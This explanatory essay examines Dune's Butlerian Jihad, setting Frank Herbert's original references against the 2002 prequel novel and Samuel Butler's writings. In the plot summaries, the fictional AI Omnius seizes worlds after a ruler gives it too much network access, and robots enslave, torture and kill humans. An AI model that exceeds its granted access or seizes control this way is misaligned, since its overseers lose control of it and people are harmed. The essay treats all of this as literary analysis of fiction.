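# Dune: The Butlerian Jihad (2002): the novel, Frank Herbert's original and the use of the phrase in AI debates

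## What was the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's own novels?

*Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a science fiction novel that Brian Herbert wrote with Kevin J. Anderson, is about a human revolt against an empire run by an AI called Omnius. Brian's father, Frank Herbert, invented the Butlerian Jihad for *Dune* (1965) as an event in the remote past. He returned to it in several sequels, the last of them *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), but never narrated it. Dune Novels' *The Butlerian Jihad*, the 2002 novel's official page, describes the book as the story of a war that readers had known only from "tantalizing hints and clues".

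Frank Herbert's six Dune novels take place many thousands of years from now in the Imperium, an interstellar empire that has spaceships and force shields but no computers, so people do the computing. A Mentat, for instance, is a person trained to store vast amounts of data and calculate probabilities from them, and a noble house employs one much as a modern government employs analysts and their software. The first novel follows Paul Atreides, a duke's son who becomes the prophet of a desert people and the figurehead of a holy war. The Butlerian Jihad took place some ten thousand years earlier and explains why the Imperium has no computers. In *Frank Herbert* (1981), an early critical study, O'Reilly calls it the fundamental fact of the Imperium's history.

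### The passages, book by book

The most precise statement is in the glossary of *Dune*, which defines the Butlerian Jihad, also called the Great Revolt, as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It dates the revolt from 201 B.G. to 108 B.G., a span of 93 years. B.G. means "before Guild", or before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which holds a monopoly on travel between the stars. According to the entry, the revolt's chief commandment survives in the Orange Catholic Bible, the merged scripture of the Dune universe: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

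The novel's opening scene partly explains the revolt. Reverend Mother Mohiam belongs to the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that trains its members in politics and in control of mind and body. She tells the fifteen-year-old Paul that people once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers by reciting the commandment, and Mohiam says the scripture should instead have forbidden a machine made "to counterfeit a human mind". She adds that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

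Frank Herbert gives a third account in the appendix to *Dune* on religion, written in the voice of a future historian. After eleven thousand years of space travel came "two generations of chaos", in which "the god of machine-logic was overthrown among the masses" and a new principle arose: "Man may not be replaced." Two generations is a loose fit for 93 years, and the historian does not explain the difference. Afterwards the leaders of religions "whose followers had spilled the blood of billions" began to meet. To end religious violence, their commission of translators worked for seven years and produced the Orange Catholic Bible, which contains the commandment. The project provoked riots while it was under way, which historians in the story estimate took eighty million lives, and mobs lynched eighteen of the delegates within two months of their return home.

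*Dune notes*, an online commentary on the series, collects further fragments from the sequels. In *Dune Messiah* (1969) the conspirator Scytale reflects that computers have inspired distrust ever since the Jihad wiped thinking machines from "most of the universe". The phrase leaves open whether some survived. A passage about a fencing machine describes a time when people were "guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains". By this point the taboo covers more than machinery. Mohiam is appalled when Paul suggests artificial insemination, because she believes the lessons of the Jihad rule out any hint that "men might be bred on the level of animals".

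*Children of Dune* (1976) probably comes closest to showing the revolt itself. Paul's son, Leto II, has his ancestors' memories and relives one in which a preacher addresses the faithful in a wooden hall lit by flames. "Humans must set their own guidelines," the preacher says, then calls the Jihad a "dump program," a term from computing, and declares, "We dump the things which destroy us as humans!" In the same novel, Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memories, wishes she had "a compliant machine" in place of her Mentat, Duncan Idaho, because she thinks nobody could ever distrust a machine.

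In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto II, who has ruled for thousands of years, gives his own interpretation: "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines." He says humans had set the machines "to usurp our sense of beauty" and the selfhood from which people make living judgments. The machine-attitude is a habit of mind that can outlast the machines. Frank Herbert gives an example elsewhere in the series, a man whose "gods were Routine and Records". The man repeats the rule against thinking machines, but everything he does shows that he prefers "statistics to individuals".

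The last relevant remark, and the least flattering, is in *Chapterhouse: Dune*, where Odrade, the head of the Bene Gesserit, recognises the force that had driven the Jihad as "mob motivation".

### Gaps in the account

These passages show that the Jihad was long, popular, religious in temper and very violent, but they give little detail about the fighting. Frank Herbert names no leader and describes no battle. The "masses" of the appendix and the preacher's congregation belong to the rebels' side, but he does not identify their opponents, who might have been machines, the people who owned machines, or ordinary people who wanted to keep theirs. The appendix attributes the bloodshed to the followers of religions, and it is unclear how many of the billions of dead were killed in the revolt.

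Frank Herbert also does not state whether the machines ever acted against people on their own initiative. In Mohiam's version, the enslavers are "other men with machines". The line about an artificial intelligence that "guided" humanity comes closer to describing rule by machines, but "guided" does not necessarily imply tyranny. The glossary mentions conscious robots, so machines with purposes of their own are at least possible. However, Piter de Vries, a Mentat in *Dune*, tells his employer that he could outperform the old computers, which would be an odd claim if they had conquered humanity. Machines that hunt human beings do appear in *God Emperor of Dune*, but in a vision of a future that Leto II is trying to prevent.

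The novelist Benjamin Labatut writes that Frank Herbert left "only the faintest outlines" of the Butlerian Jihad, in a Harper's essay that (Roughly) Daily's *We ceased to be the lunatic fringe. We're now the lunatic core* (2024) reprints at length. Labatut nevertheless describes it as a war on computers and robots that had almost entirely enslaved humanity, which is more than Mohiam tells Paul.

Frank Herbert's other writing gives some idea of what he had in mind, although none of it settles the point. O'Reilly quotes a piece he wrote for the San Francisco Examiner in 1968, three years after *Dune*, which looks back on the present from the year 2068. In it "people revolted against computer control" around the turn of the century and destroyed most of the computers, because those in power had used stored data to "harass and persecute" anyone whose views differed from the majority's. The computers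 in this account are plainly instruments, and the rebels object to how they were used. O'Reilly suggests that the Jihad may have grown out of the same public fear of computers. Frank Herbert took a similar line in *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers from around 1980, where he dismissed the prospect of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence as "good science fiction drama" that would not happen. He wrote that the fault lies in how people use their tools and in "the beliefs we invest in them". The later argument over the 2002 book is partly about how much weight such remarks should carry against the novels.

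### The ban and the society around it

Frank Herbert describes the consequences of the Jihad in far more detail than its events. On a narrow reading, the commandment forbids only artificial minds, but the people of the Imperium also do without ordinary computers, and the glossary lists "computers" as a target separate from "conscious robots". Even the fencing machine in *Dune Messiah*, a training device, carries "the taint of old immorality". Other machines remain in daily use, including spaceships, weapons and the huge vehicles that harvest spice, the drug on which the empire's economy depends. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, describes the outcome as a technology brought to a "specialized and codified halt", with an index of acceptable machines and with higher mathematics largely confined to the Spacing Guild.

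The Ixians, who specialise in advanced devices, work at the edge of what the ban permits. The *Dune* glossary lists their planet, Ix, and another, Richese, as worlds that escaped the more severe effects of the Jihad. In the sequels the Ixians build devices "in the image of the mind", which Frank Herbert describes as "the very thing which had ignited the Jihad's destruction and slaughter". This is one of his few direct statements of the cause, and it gives the cause as the making of such machines, without mentioning anything the machines did. The emperor Leto II relies on Ixian equipment himself, so the prohibition has weakened even at the top of the empire.

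With computers gone, schools arose to train people for the work. Three matter most in the novels:

- Mentats took over calculation and analysis.
- The navigators of the Spacing Guild combine intensive mathematics with spice, which gives them a limited view of the future and lets them steer safely between stars.
- The Bene Gesserit cultivate perception, bodily control and political influence, and run a secret breeding programme.

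O'Reilly sees in this "the birth agony of a new science of the subjective," in which people who had trusted instruments learned to trust disciplined awareness. He points out that Mentats work partly by intuition, so they are not simply computers made of flesh. Relying on Mentats also caused problems. Scytale notices that the old hatred of computers has spread to the Mentats who replaced them, and Alia complains that Duncan Idaho, as a human adviser, has limitations and loyalties of his own.

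Society under the ban is feudal. Noble houses hold planets as fiefs under an emperor, and the rule of rank is "a place for every man and every man in his place". DiTommaso connects this hierarchy to the Jihad, arguing that when power depends on trained people instead of machines, the best training goes to those of the highest rank and differences between people widen. Warfare also comes to depend on trained people. Personal shields make the most powerful guns too dangerous to use, so victory depends on elite soldiers who fight hand to hand.

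The ban does not fully explain the feudal order, though. DiTommaso notes that the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, had already been meeting for two thousand years in the period just after the revolt, so it must be much older than the Jihad. O'Reilly reports that Frank Herbert considered feudalism a natural condition into which people fall when they let others decide for them. Mohiam complains that people in the age of machines handed over their thinking and ended up with masters, but people in the Imperium have masters too.

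### Samuel Butler and the name

Frank Herbert's novels do not explain the word "Butlerian". The usual explanation is that it refers to Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer who spent several years as a young man in New Zealand, where he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* traced a line of descent from the lever to the great steamship of the day and proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms. It argued that machines evolve as species do, with human beings in the role of natural selection because they keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

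Butler did not expect humanity's machine successors to be cruel. Humanity would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live more comfortably than before, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. The danger he described was gradual subservience, which he already saw in the number of people who spent their lives tending machinery. He then abruptly proposes a remedy: "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with every machine destroyed. If readers find this impossible, he adds, the servitude has already begun. The tone is at least partly satirical, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the proposal.

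Butler's view changed. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of early ideas about evolving machines, describes a second letter, from 1865, in which he treated machines as extensions of the human body that might improve the species. He was gloomier again in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a later preface to the book, he recalls that the 1863 letter was the first part of it he wrote. The narrator visits a hidden country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier, after a scholar persuaded them of the danger. In a treatise that fills three chapters, the scholar argues that although machines have little consciousness now, this offers no security "against the ultimate development of mechanical consciousness", because machines advance much faster than animals do. The Erewhonians destroyed their machines because of what the machines might become,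 and they fought a civil war over the decision.

Both Butler and Herbert imagine a society that deliberately destroyed its machines long ago and still lives by the prohibition, and both worry about dependence at least as much as about attack. The surname therefore seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Sci Phi Journal states outright that the name alludes to Samuel Butler, while Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reports only that Butler's letter "is thought to have inspired" the Jihad. Neither cites a statement by Frank Herbert, so the allusion is best regarded as a very probable inference from the name and the subject matter. Readers had made the connection before the 2002 novel appeared. In *Re: Erewhon by Samuel Butler*, a message to an online mailing list, Greg Burch (2001) congratulates the science fiction writer Damien Broderick for spotting it and admits to having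 missed it when reading *Dune*.

/Film's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* gives a different origin for "Butlerian" within the fiction, tracing it to Manion Butler, a child whose death sets off the revolt in the later books. He is the son of Serena Butler, a central character of the 2002 novel, and his story does not explain why Frank Herbert chose the name in 1965.

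## What happens in the 2002 novel, and how do its machines come to rule?

Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson had already written three prequels together, all set in the decades before *Dune*, when Tor published *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* in the autumn of 2002. The 624-page novel opens their second trilogy, Legends of Dune, which is set more than ten thousand years before *Dune*. It reached number 7 on the New York Times bestseller list in its second week. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2002) also ranked it number 7, two places below Tom Clancy's *Red Rabbit*.

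Reviewers disagreed about the novel. Kirkus Reviews (2002) credited it with "ideas aplenty" but called it "shallow, unsubtle, and tepid", and described its pitch as "Star Wars: Dune". Publishers Weekly reviewed it favourably, praising its fast pace and philosophical musings "that would make the elder Herbert proud". Pauline Finch, writing in Bookreporter, admired long stretches of the prose but found the book cluttered and so violent that the gore soon stopped being shocking and was merely disgusting.

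### The takeover

The novel's prologue, which Worlds Without End reproduces on its *Dune* page, explains how the machines came to power long before the main story. In the last days of the Old Empire, which has spread from Earth across the stars, most people let efficient machines do their everyday work and gradually "ceased to think, or dream". At this stage no machine has been hostile, and nobody has forced people to depend on machines.

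A visionary who calls himself Tlaloc, after an ancient god of rain, tries to rouse the crowds and fails, but he attracts a few followers, and they plot to overthrow the empire's rulers. The twenty conspirators later call themselves the Titans. Besides Tlaloc, the most important here are Agamemnon, the general; Juno, his lover and a gifted tactician; Barbarossa, a programmer; and Xerxes, a former prince who, according to the fan-run encyclopedia Dune Wiki, put up money for the plot.

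The twenty Titans are too few to conquer the empire alone, so they use its machines. Barbarossa turns these machines, which were built to serve, into soldiers by giving their AI brains some human characteristics, "including the ambition to conquer". With these forces the Titans take most of the known galaxy. Some planets on the fringes hold out and form the League of Nobles, an alliance of free humans. Up to this point the novel fits Reverend Mother Mohiam's account in *Dune*, in which men with machines enslave other people.

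Tlaloc dies in an accident less than ten years later, which reminds Agamemnon that the Titans are mortal. He and Juno have their brains surgically moved into preservation canisters that fit into a variety of mechanical bodies. The other Titans do the same as they age. The novel calls these combinations of human brain and machine "cymeks". The cymeks rule for a century, relying on increasingly sophisticated computers and robots to keep order, much as the citizens of the Old Empire had relied on machines for their chores.

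Xerxes, who carries the habit furthest, gives too much access to the AI network that helps him govern so that he has more time for his pleasures. The network seizes the planet, spreads to others before the cymeks can warn one another, and names itself Omnius. Dune Wiki identifies the first planet to fall as Ix. It adds that Omnius kept some of the ambitions that Barbarossa had given the machines for the Titans' own rebellion, which explains why it wanted to take over once Xerxes' laziness gave it the chance.

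Barbarossa had at least taken the precaution of programming Omnius not to kill the Titans, according to Dune Wiki's articles on Omnius and on the Titans, though the prologue does not mention it. The Titans live on under Omnius for centuries, but it takes their planets, keeps them under constant supervision and makes them its servants. The precaution does not protect the rest of humanity. The Titans silently resent their position and commission grandiose statues of themselves as they were in their days of glory.

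By the time of the revolt, Omnius has held the Synchronized Worlds, its empire of captured planets, "for a thousand years", a round figure from the prologue. Dune Wiki dates the takeover to 1182 B.G. and the human revolt to 201 B.G., 981 years later.

### Omnius as a ruler

Omnius, also called the evermind, has a copy of itself on each of its planets. The copies are technically equals, although the one on Earth has the title Omnius Prime. Update ships keep them synchronized by carrying recent versions of the evermind between planets in spheres of gel circuitry. The ships fly faster than light, but the journeys still take time, and Omnius uses this clumsy method because it has found nothing better.

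Omnius is hard to kill because destroying one copy leaves all the others running. The copies also become different from one another between updates. The Omnius on Earth tolerates the robot Erasmus's experiments, while the one on Corrin has little patience with him. On Giedi Prime, which the machines capture from the League early in the war, the local Omnius launches many probes that can build new machine colonies in uncharted space. The other copies never learn of the project.

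The update ships that carry Omnius's memory around the empire are another weakness, because whoever controls one can decide what a distant copy of Omnius knows. One of them, the *Dream Voyager*, has a robot captain, Seurat, and a human co-pilot, Vorian Atreides. Vorian is Agamemnon's son and a trustee, a privileged human who serves the machines willingly, so the updates are safe only while he stays loyal. In the second book of the trilogy, after Vorian has changed sides, he writes a computer virus that Seurat unwittingly delivers to Omnius.

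### Erasmus

Synchronization normally applies to robots as well as the evermind, and it erases a robot's own memories and experience. A few machines are exempt. According to Dune Wiki's *Independent robot*, Seurat is exempt because he works as a pilot, but Erasmus became independent through an accident. He was lost in a crevasse for years with nothing to do but think, and developed an individuality that synchronization would have erased.

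Erasmus wants to understand human beings completely so that thinking machines can become truly superior to them. He is particularly interested in emotion and creativity, which he studies by torturing and vivisecting the people in his slave pens. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called him a thinking machine "Hannibal Lecter" and thought his detached, Spock-like reflections greatly enlivened the book. NetMassimo's blog review, *The Butlerian Jihad by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson*, says that Erasmus learns so little from years of research that he sometimes resembles a parody of Data, the *Star Trek* android who studies people to become more like them. His lack of insight matters to the plot because he later kills a child, apparently without foreseeing how people will respond.

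Erasmus also bets Omnius that even the most favoured humans are unreliable. Omnius picks some trustees it considers loyal, and Erasmus tries to turn them against the machines. Omnius warns that it will exterminate humanity if people prove too unpredictable, which dismays Erasmus because he would lose his test subjects. The bet gives him a reason to encourage disloyalty that could bring down the empire he lives in.

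### The rising on Earth

The main story begins in 203 B.G., when the machines break a long stalemate with the League. Cymeks lead an attack on Salusa Secundus, the League's capital world, and get through a weak point in its defensive shield that the shield's inventor, Tio Holtzman, had overlooked. Xavier Harkonnen, a young officer, leads the defence and saves the planet, but with heavy losses. The machines then conquer Giedi Prime.

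Serena Butler, Xavier's fiancée and the daughter of the League's viceroy, has been trying to unite the quarrelling free planets against Omnius. She goes to Giedi Prime with a small commando team. The League soon wins the planet back, but Barbarossa has captured Serena, and she becomes a slave of Erasmus on Earth. There she realises she is pregnant with Xavier's child. She gives birth to a boy and names him Manion, after her father.

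Erasmus has taken a liking to Serena and finds her baby, Manion, a distraction. He removes her uterus and later kills Manion in front of her.

The slaves on Earth already have many reasons to revolt, and Iblis Ginjo, a trustee who directs human workers for the machines, has been hoping to lead them. His position gives him an audience and some freedom to plan. Manion's death angers the slaves enough to revolt, and Ginjo organises the rising. Vorian, who has also grown fond of Serena, learns of the murder and realises that he has been deceived. He betrays the machines and escapes from Earth with Serena and Ginjo. Erasmus had argued that loyal trustees could turn against the machines, as Vorian and Ginjo have now done.

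Omnius responds by ordering the extermination of every human slave on Earth and sends an update ship to warn the other Synchronized Worlds and pass on the order. Meanwhile, Serena reaches Salusa Secundus, where her story enrages the League. Xavier proposes a nuclear strike on Earth, and the League carries it out, destroying the planet and its copy of Omnius. Vorian captures the copy of Omnius on the update ship before it can deliver its message. The Omnius on Corrin, which takes over as Omnius Prime, therefore does not know the details of the wager. Erasmus is the only machine left that remembers them, and he keeps quiet.

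Humanity's first victory in the Jihad is the destruction of its own home world. According to the opening of *Historie Duny*, a Czech edition of the second book, the strike killed everyone still on Earth. The narrator, writing more than twenty years later, considers it only the introduction to a very long struggle.

### How a death becomes a holy war

Serena's "passionate grief" ignites the war, as Tor Publishing Group's *Dune* page says, but the plot gives at least as much weight to Ginjo's use of it. Erasmus had killed many people before Manion, and none of those deaths led to a crusade. Manion's does because his mother, Serena, belongs to the League's ruling family, survives to tell her story, and has with her Ginjo, a gifted agitator who knows how to use it.

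The dead child becomes Manion the Innocent, the first martyr of the Jihad. Serena becomes its Priestess, Xavier and Vorian its leading generals, and Ginjo takes the title of Grand Patriarch. By the time of the second book, Ginjo, who used to run slave gangs for the machines, also heads the Jihad Council, an emergency government body, and has great political power among free humans. The Czech edition's narrator does not doubt Serena's faith, but wonders whether she knows everything others have done in her name and considers her little more than a puppet. Publishers Weekly's review of the second book interprets her role the same way.

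The machines are slow to recognize that religion fuels the Jihad. When Omnius does, it asks Erasmus for his information on human faiths.

Finch objects to the title on religious grounds. She thinks it distorts "jihad" into a military term, when mainstream Islam reserves the word for pilgrimage or personal spiritual discipline. She wishes the novel had used another word, but Frank Herbert chose "jihad" in 1965. The 2002 novel adds a cynical account of how such a war becomes religious.

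Slavery is also legal on some League planets, including Poritrin, where Holtzman works under the patronage of its ruler, Lord Niko Bludd. Slavers bring a young man called Ishmael there. He belongs to the Zensunni, a religious people whose descendants are the Fremen, the desert people of *Dune*. He and another slave, Aliid, try to sabotage one of Holtzman's experiments, and both come under the influence of Bel Moulay, who leads a slave uprising. Bludd's soldiers suppress it, then mutilate and execute Moulay. The other slaves receive an amnesty because of the pressing war with Omnius.

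The novel contains two slave revolts with similar causes. Ginjo becomes a Grand Patriarch for leading the one on Earth, while Moulay dies for leading the one on Poritrin. The reviewer NetMassimo compares Bludd and Holtzman to Omnius and Erasmus, since each pair consists of a ruler and an inquirer who use captive people. NetMassimo considers the comparison obvious and wants more depth than the novel supplies, which is a fair criticism. Still, the comparison complicates a story that might otherwise treat everyone outside the machine empire as free.

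### The end of the war

The war continues for two more novels. In *The Machine Crusade* (2003) humanity is growing tired of fighting, so Serena travels to Corrin, supposedly to negotiate a peace, and deliberately provokes Omnius into making a martyr of her. *The Battle of Corrin* (2004) begins decades later, in 108 B.G., when the machines release a virus that directly kills 43 per cent of its victims. Rayna Butler, Serena's great-grandniece, survives the disease and claims to have seen Serena in a vision. She founds the Cult of Serena, whose members smash anything that resembles a thinking machine, including medical equipment the sick need, but keep using spaceships. The novel credits Rayna with the commandment against machines "in the likeness of a human mind". In the same year the League sends unreliable new ships that can fold space to bomb every Synchronized World at once. The raids destroy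 every copy of Omnius except the one on Corrin and kill billions of people, including all the human slaves on the bombed planets. The League then declares the Jihad over, in the year Frank Herbert's glossary gives for its end, but has to blockade Corrin for another twenty years. When its forces attack, Erasmus has placed two million captives in orbit as human shields, in containers that will explode if the fleet advances. He disables the explosives to save Gilbertus Albans, a human he has raised as a son, who has slipped aboard one of the containers. The attackers destroy the last Omnius, but only after it has sent a signal into deep space.

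## How far does the 2002 novel depart from Frank Herbert's version?

Critics of the 2002 novel accuse Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson of changing what the Butlerian Jihad was about. They say Frank Herbert imagined a revolt against dependence on machines and against the people who ruled through them, and that the later authors turned it into a war of survival against a hostile AI. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* leans towards the older reading, saying that the Imperium outlawed AI, though "not for the reasons you may think". The publisher acknowledges no such difference in its blurb, which, as Apple Books prints it, credits Frank Herbert himself with a war in which humans "wrested their freedom" from thinking machines.

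The television series *Dune: Prophecy* uses the later version of the war. A voice-over recounts it as huge war machines march across a battlefield. Space.com's *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?* calls this account "far more dramatic" and traces it to the 2002 novel.

### The case from the text

*Dune notes*, a compilation by the writer Gwern Branwen from around 2010, goes through the passages where Frank Herbert mentions the Jihad and argues that they do not fit a rebellion against machines bent on exterminating humanity. The compilation draws partly on forum discussions.

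Much of the argument concerns what Frank Herbert's characters leave out. *Dune Messiah* describes people as once having been "guided" by computers, and Branwen thinks that saying this of Omnius would be like a historian writing that the Nazis "governed" the Jews. The preacher in *Children of Dune* complains that machines cannot set guidelines for human beings, and Branwen asks whether anyone in a zombie film ever rallied the survivors with a speech like that. This is a good point, because the preacher is trying to win support for the revolt and would have good reason to mention massacres if there had been any. When Leto II explains the Jihad in *God Emperor of Dune*, he describes what people did, not what machines did to them. Humans "set those machines" to take over their judgments, and then, "Naturally, the machines were destroyed."

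Branwen also infers the cause of the Jihad from the ban that followed it. If the problem had been a murderous AI, a ban on autonomous machines would have been enough, without a principle as broad as "Man may not be replaced" or Reverend Mother Mohiam's horror of artificial insemination. Frank Herbert writes that the making of devices in the image of the mind "ignited" the Jihad, from which Branwen concludes that people abhorred the machines for what they were rather than for anything they did. In the 2002 novel, the robot Erasmus ignites the revolt by murdering a child, so Frank Herbert's "ignited" passage is probably the hardest to reconcile with it.

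The most elaborate argument that no AI enslaved humanity in Herbert's version is Branwen's ten-step proof by contradiction. It concerns Paul's sister Alia, who has ancestral memories of the Jihad and so would know about Omnius if it had existed. She longs for a "compliant" machine that could advise her as well as a Mentat does, which would have to be a powerful AI, and she thinks nobody could ever distrust such a machine. Branwen argues that she could not believe this if she remembered an AI enslaving humanity.

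The proof assumes that Alia has consulted her memories and is thinking clearly, although one of her ancestors takes possession of her during the same novel. It also overlooks that, in the 2002 story, the machines of the Old Empire served people obediently until the Titan Barbarossa gave them ambition. Alia could remember both the obedient machines and the ambitious ones, and want the obedient ones. Her belief that no machine could ever be distrusted would still be odd, so the passage counts against the novel but falls well short of proof.

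Branwen's argument about "mob motivation", the force that Odrade sees behind the Jihad in *Chapterhouse: Dune*, is weaker. It holds that people fighting for their lives need no such motivation, but leaders in real wars of survival have still had to rouse their populations. In the 2002 novel, the League's long war becomes a crusade only through the agitator Iblis Ginjo, whose followers fit Odrade's phrase quite well.

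### What the text leaves open

Frank Herbert leaves more room for dangerous machines than Branwen allows. The glossary of *Dune* lists "conscious robots" among the targets of the Jihad, and its entry on the Bene Gesserit also mentions robots, alongside the "so-called 'thinking machines'". Conscious robots need not be hostile, and "so-called" suggests doubt about whether the other machines could think. But if the revolt was aimed only at human owners, it is unclear why the robots' consciousness mattered.

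The evidence also consists of a few sentences spread over six novels, many of them spoken or thought by characters with a stake in the matter. Mohiam and Odrade belong to a school that trains people to take the place of machines, and Leto II is a tyrant explaining himself to posterity. William Touponce argues in *Frank Herbert* (1988), a critical study with the same title as O'Reilly's, that the series works as a conversation in which every voice is "qualified, questioned, even subverted, by others". He warns against equating a character's words with the author's intentions, though he thinks Leto II embodies many of Frank Herbert's ideas. If he is right, Leto II's account deserves more weight than the rest, and it supports Branwen.

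*God Emperor of Dune* also contains the best evidence on the other side. Siona, a young rebel from Leto II's breeding program, has a vision of humanity's extinction, with the last people cowering in burrows as "seeking machines" close in. Touponce connects the vision with a weapon that the Ixians, the makers of forbidden devices, once contemplated. This self-improving weapon with a machine mind would have sought out living things and reduced them to inorganic matter. Leto II responds by breeding people whom no such machine can track. One comment in *Dune notes* compares the hunters to Berserkers, the life-destroying machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction.

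Frank Herbert also imagined a machine with a will of its own in *Destination: Void*, published in 1966, a year after *Dune*. In that novel, the crew of a colony ship has to build an artificial consciousness to survive. Touponce describes the result as a rogue god that demands worship. Frank Herbert had therefore already written about dangerous AI before Brian Herbert and Anderson did.

The 2002 novel does, however, move the machine threat from a possible future that Siona sees to the Jihad itself. The machines in her vision probably begin as a weapon that people chose to make. Leto II remembers the Jihad through his ancestors, and an earlier war against machines would be an obvious precedent for the danger he fears. Yet he explains the Jihad in terms of beauty and selfhood. Branwen's reading fits these passages better than the 2002 plot does, although the passages do not rule out machines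 that acted for themselves.

### What the novel does to Mohiam's warning

The 2002 novel keeps Mohiam's warning to Paul as the first stage of its history, with the Titans as the sort of people she warns him about. It then adds a second stage, in which the machines take over from their owners because the rulers have come to depend on them just as their subjects did. Mohiam does not consider what happens when the enslavers also turn their thinking over to machines. The novel offers a reasonable guess through the lazy Titan Xerxes, and this is the strongest argument for regarding it as an extension of Frank Herbert's idea.

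The addition changes who is to blame, however. Mohiam blames only humans, both those who gave up thinking and those who took advantage of them. The novel also traces the disaster to human failings, but these date from about a thousand years before the main story. The people who fight Omnius inherited the problem, and machines do the enslaving and most of the killing. Leto II's remark that the Jihad was aimed at a "machine-attitude" hardly applies to this war, since the League can destroy Omnius without changing any of its own habits. The remark fits only the trustees and the League's slave-owners.

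The novel also changes the purpose of the ban. In Mohiam's view, a perfectly obedient computer is still dangerous, because its owner can use it to dominate others and its users lose the ability to think for themselves. A ban based on this view would have to cover ordinary computers, and it would achieve little unless people also trained their minds. If the danger is Omnius, the commandment is mainly a safety rule against machines that might form their own purposes, which is not a reason to ban obedient computers. The novel does give a reason to fear those too, because the Titans conquered the Old Empire with machines that still obeyed them. But that conquest is background and Omnius dominates the rest of the book, so readers who remember the war and forget the prologue will get a different idea from Mohiam's of what the commandment protects people from.

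### Frank Herbert on real computers

Frank Herbert's non-fiction gives his views directly rather than through characters. He wrote the home computer guide *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980) with Max Barnard, who, according to Apple II Bits, was the computer professional who designed Herbert's home system. The two men object to calling computers "electronic brains", which they consider the most misleading name anyone has come up with. They also replace standard terms with plainer ones, using "information" for "input" and "storage" for "memory". According to Touponce, the title is what the programmer should say to the machine.

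The British edition was titled *The Home Computer Handbook*. Ansible's scathing review quotes the book's assurance that "All so-called 'computer errors' lead back to some human being". The reviewer calls this a half-truth at best, since cosmic radiation can also corrupt a computer's memory, and mocks the suggestion that elitists pretend computers are complicated to keep everyone else ignorant.

That suspicion of elites is close to Mohiam's. *Dune notes* reproduces a passage in which Frank Herbert and Barnard question "the power structures that have grown up around such systems". But their remedy is the opposite of the Jihad's. They want ordinary people to buy computers and learn to program them, so that control does not stay with a few.

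This suggests that in 1980 Frank Herbert worried much more about people with machines than about the machines themselves, but it does not show what he thought had happened in the Dune universe ten thousand years before Paul. He was encouraging nervous beginners to buy the computers of 1980, and the machine intelligence he dismissed there as science fiction was a subject he had already used in *Destination: Void*. Siona's vision appeared only a year later.

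### The question of the notes

The official description on the Dune Novels site calls the 2002 novel the work of authors "working from Frank Herbert's own notes". If those notes outlined the Jihad, they would outweigh most of the arguments above.

In an Amazon interview excerpted in *Dune notes*, Brian Herbert and Anderson described two finds of notes. Years after Frank Herbert's death, the estate's attorney told Brian Herbert about two safe-deposit keys, which led to notes for "Dune 7", the unwritten sequel to *Chapterhouse: Dune*. Brian Herbert also found boxes marked "Dune Notes" while clearing out his garage. Anderson said they used many of these for their House books, the first three prequels. Neither man mentions notes on the Jihad in the extract. The official website's FAQ gave one concrete example of borrowed material, a scene between Paul's parents in *House Harkonnen* that is unrelated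 to the Jihad.

Some fans doubt that there were any substantial notes, citing Frank Herbert's recollection that the story of *Dune* was "all in my head until it appeared on paper". But he was describing only the first novel, and Touponce quotes his handwritten working notes for *God Emperor of Dune* and *Heretics of Dune* from the archive at California State University, Fullerton. One note describes a "real physical threat" to Leto II, but the threat comes from Ixian and Tleilaxu conspirators, who use a machine as one of their tools.

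Another objection in *Dune notes* concerns the end of the series. *Chapterhouse: Dune* closes with a mysterious old couple, Daniel and Marty, whom one commenter takes to be highly evolved Face Dancers, a kind of shape-shifter. In the sequels that Brian Herbert and Anderson published as their version of Dune 7, the couple turn out to be Omnius and Erasmus. The commenter considers this a contradiction and doubts that Omnius was ever part of Frank Herbert's plan. The argument depends on how one reads an enigmatic last scene, but Brian Herbert and Anderson have not published a note that would answer it. They said on their website that they used Frank Herbert's notes "as well as their own imaginations". On the public evidence, Omnius, Erasmus and the Titans could all be their own inventions.

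### McNelly's prequel and *The Dune Encyclopedia*

The only detailed claim about what Frank Herbert would have done with the Jihad comes from Willis McNelly, a professor at Fullerton and Herbert's longtime friend. In a 1999 internet post, which *Dune notes* also reproduces, McNelly said he had proposed that they write a prequel together, with a title like "Prequel to Dune: the Butlerian Jehad". According to McNelly, Frank Herbert approved the general plot outline and a completed first chapter but died in 1986 before they could go further. They had often discussed the project by telephone, but McNelly had nothing in writing from him, so the claim rests on McNelly's memory.

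McNelly added that the prequel would have broadly followed the story in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which he edited. SF Encyclopedia's *McNelly, Willis E* calls the encyclopedia his strangest work. It is written as a reference book published within the Dune universe some five thousand years after Paul's birth, and more than forty people contributed entries.

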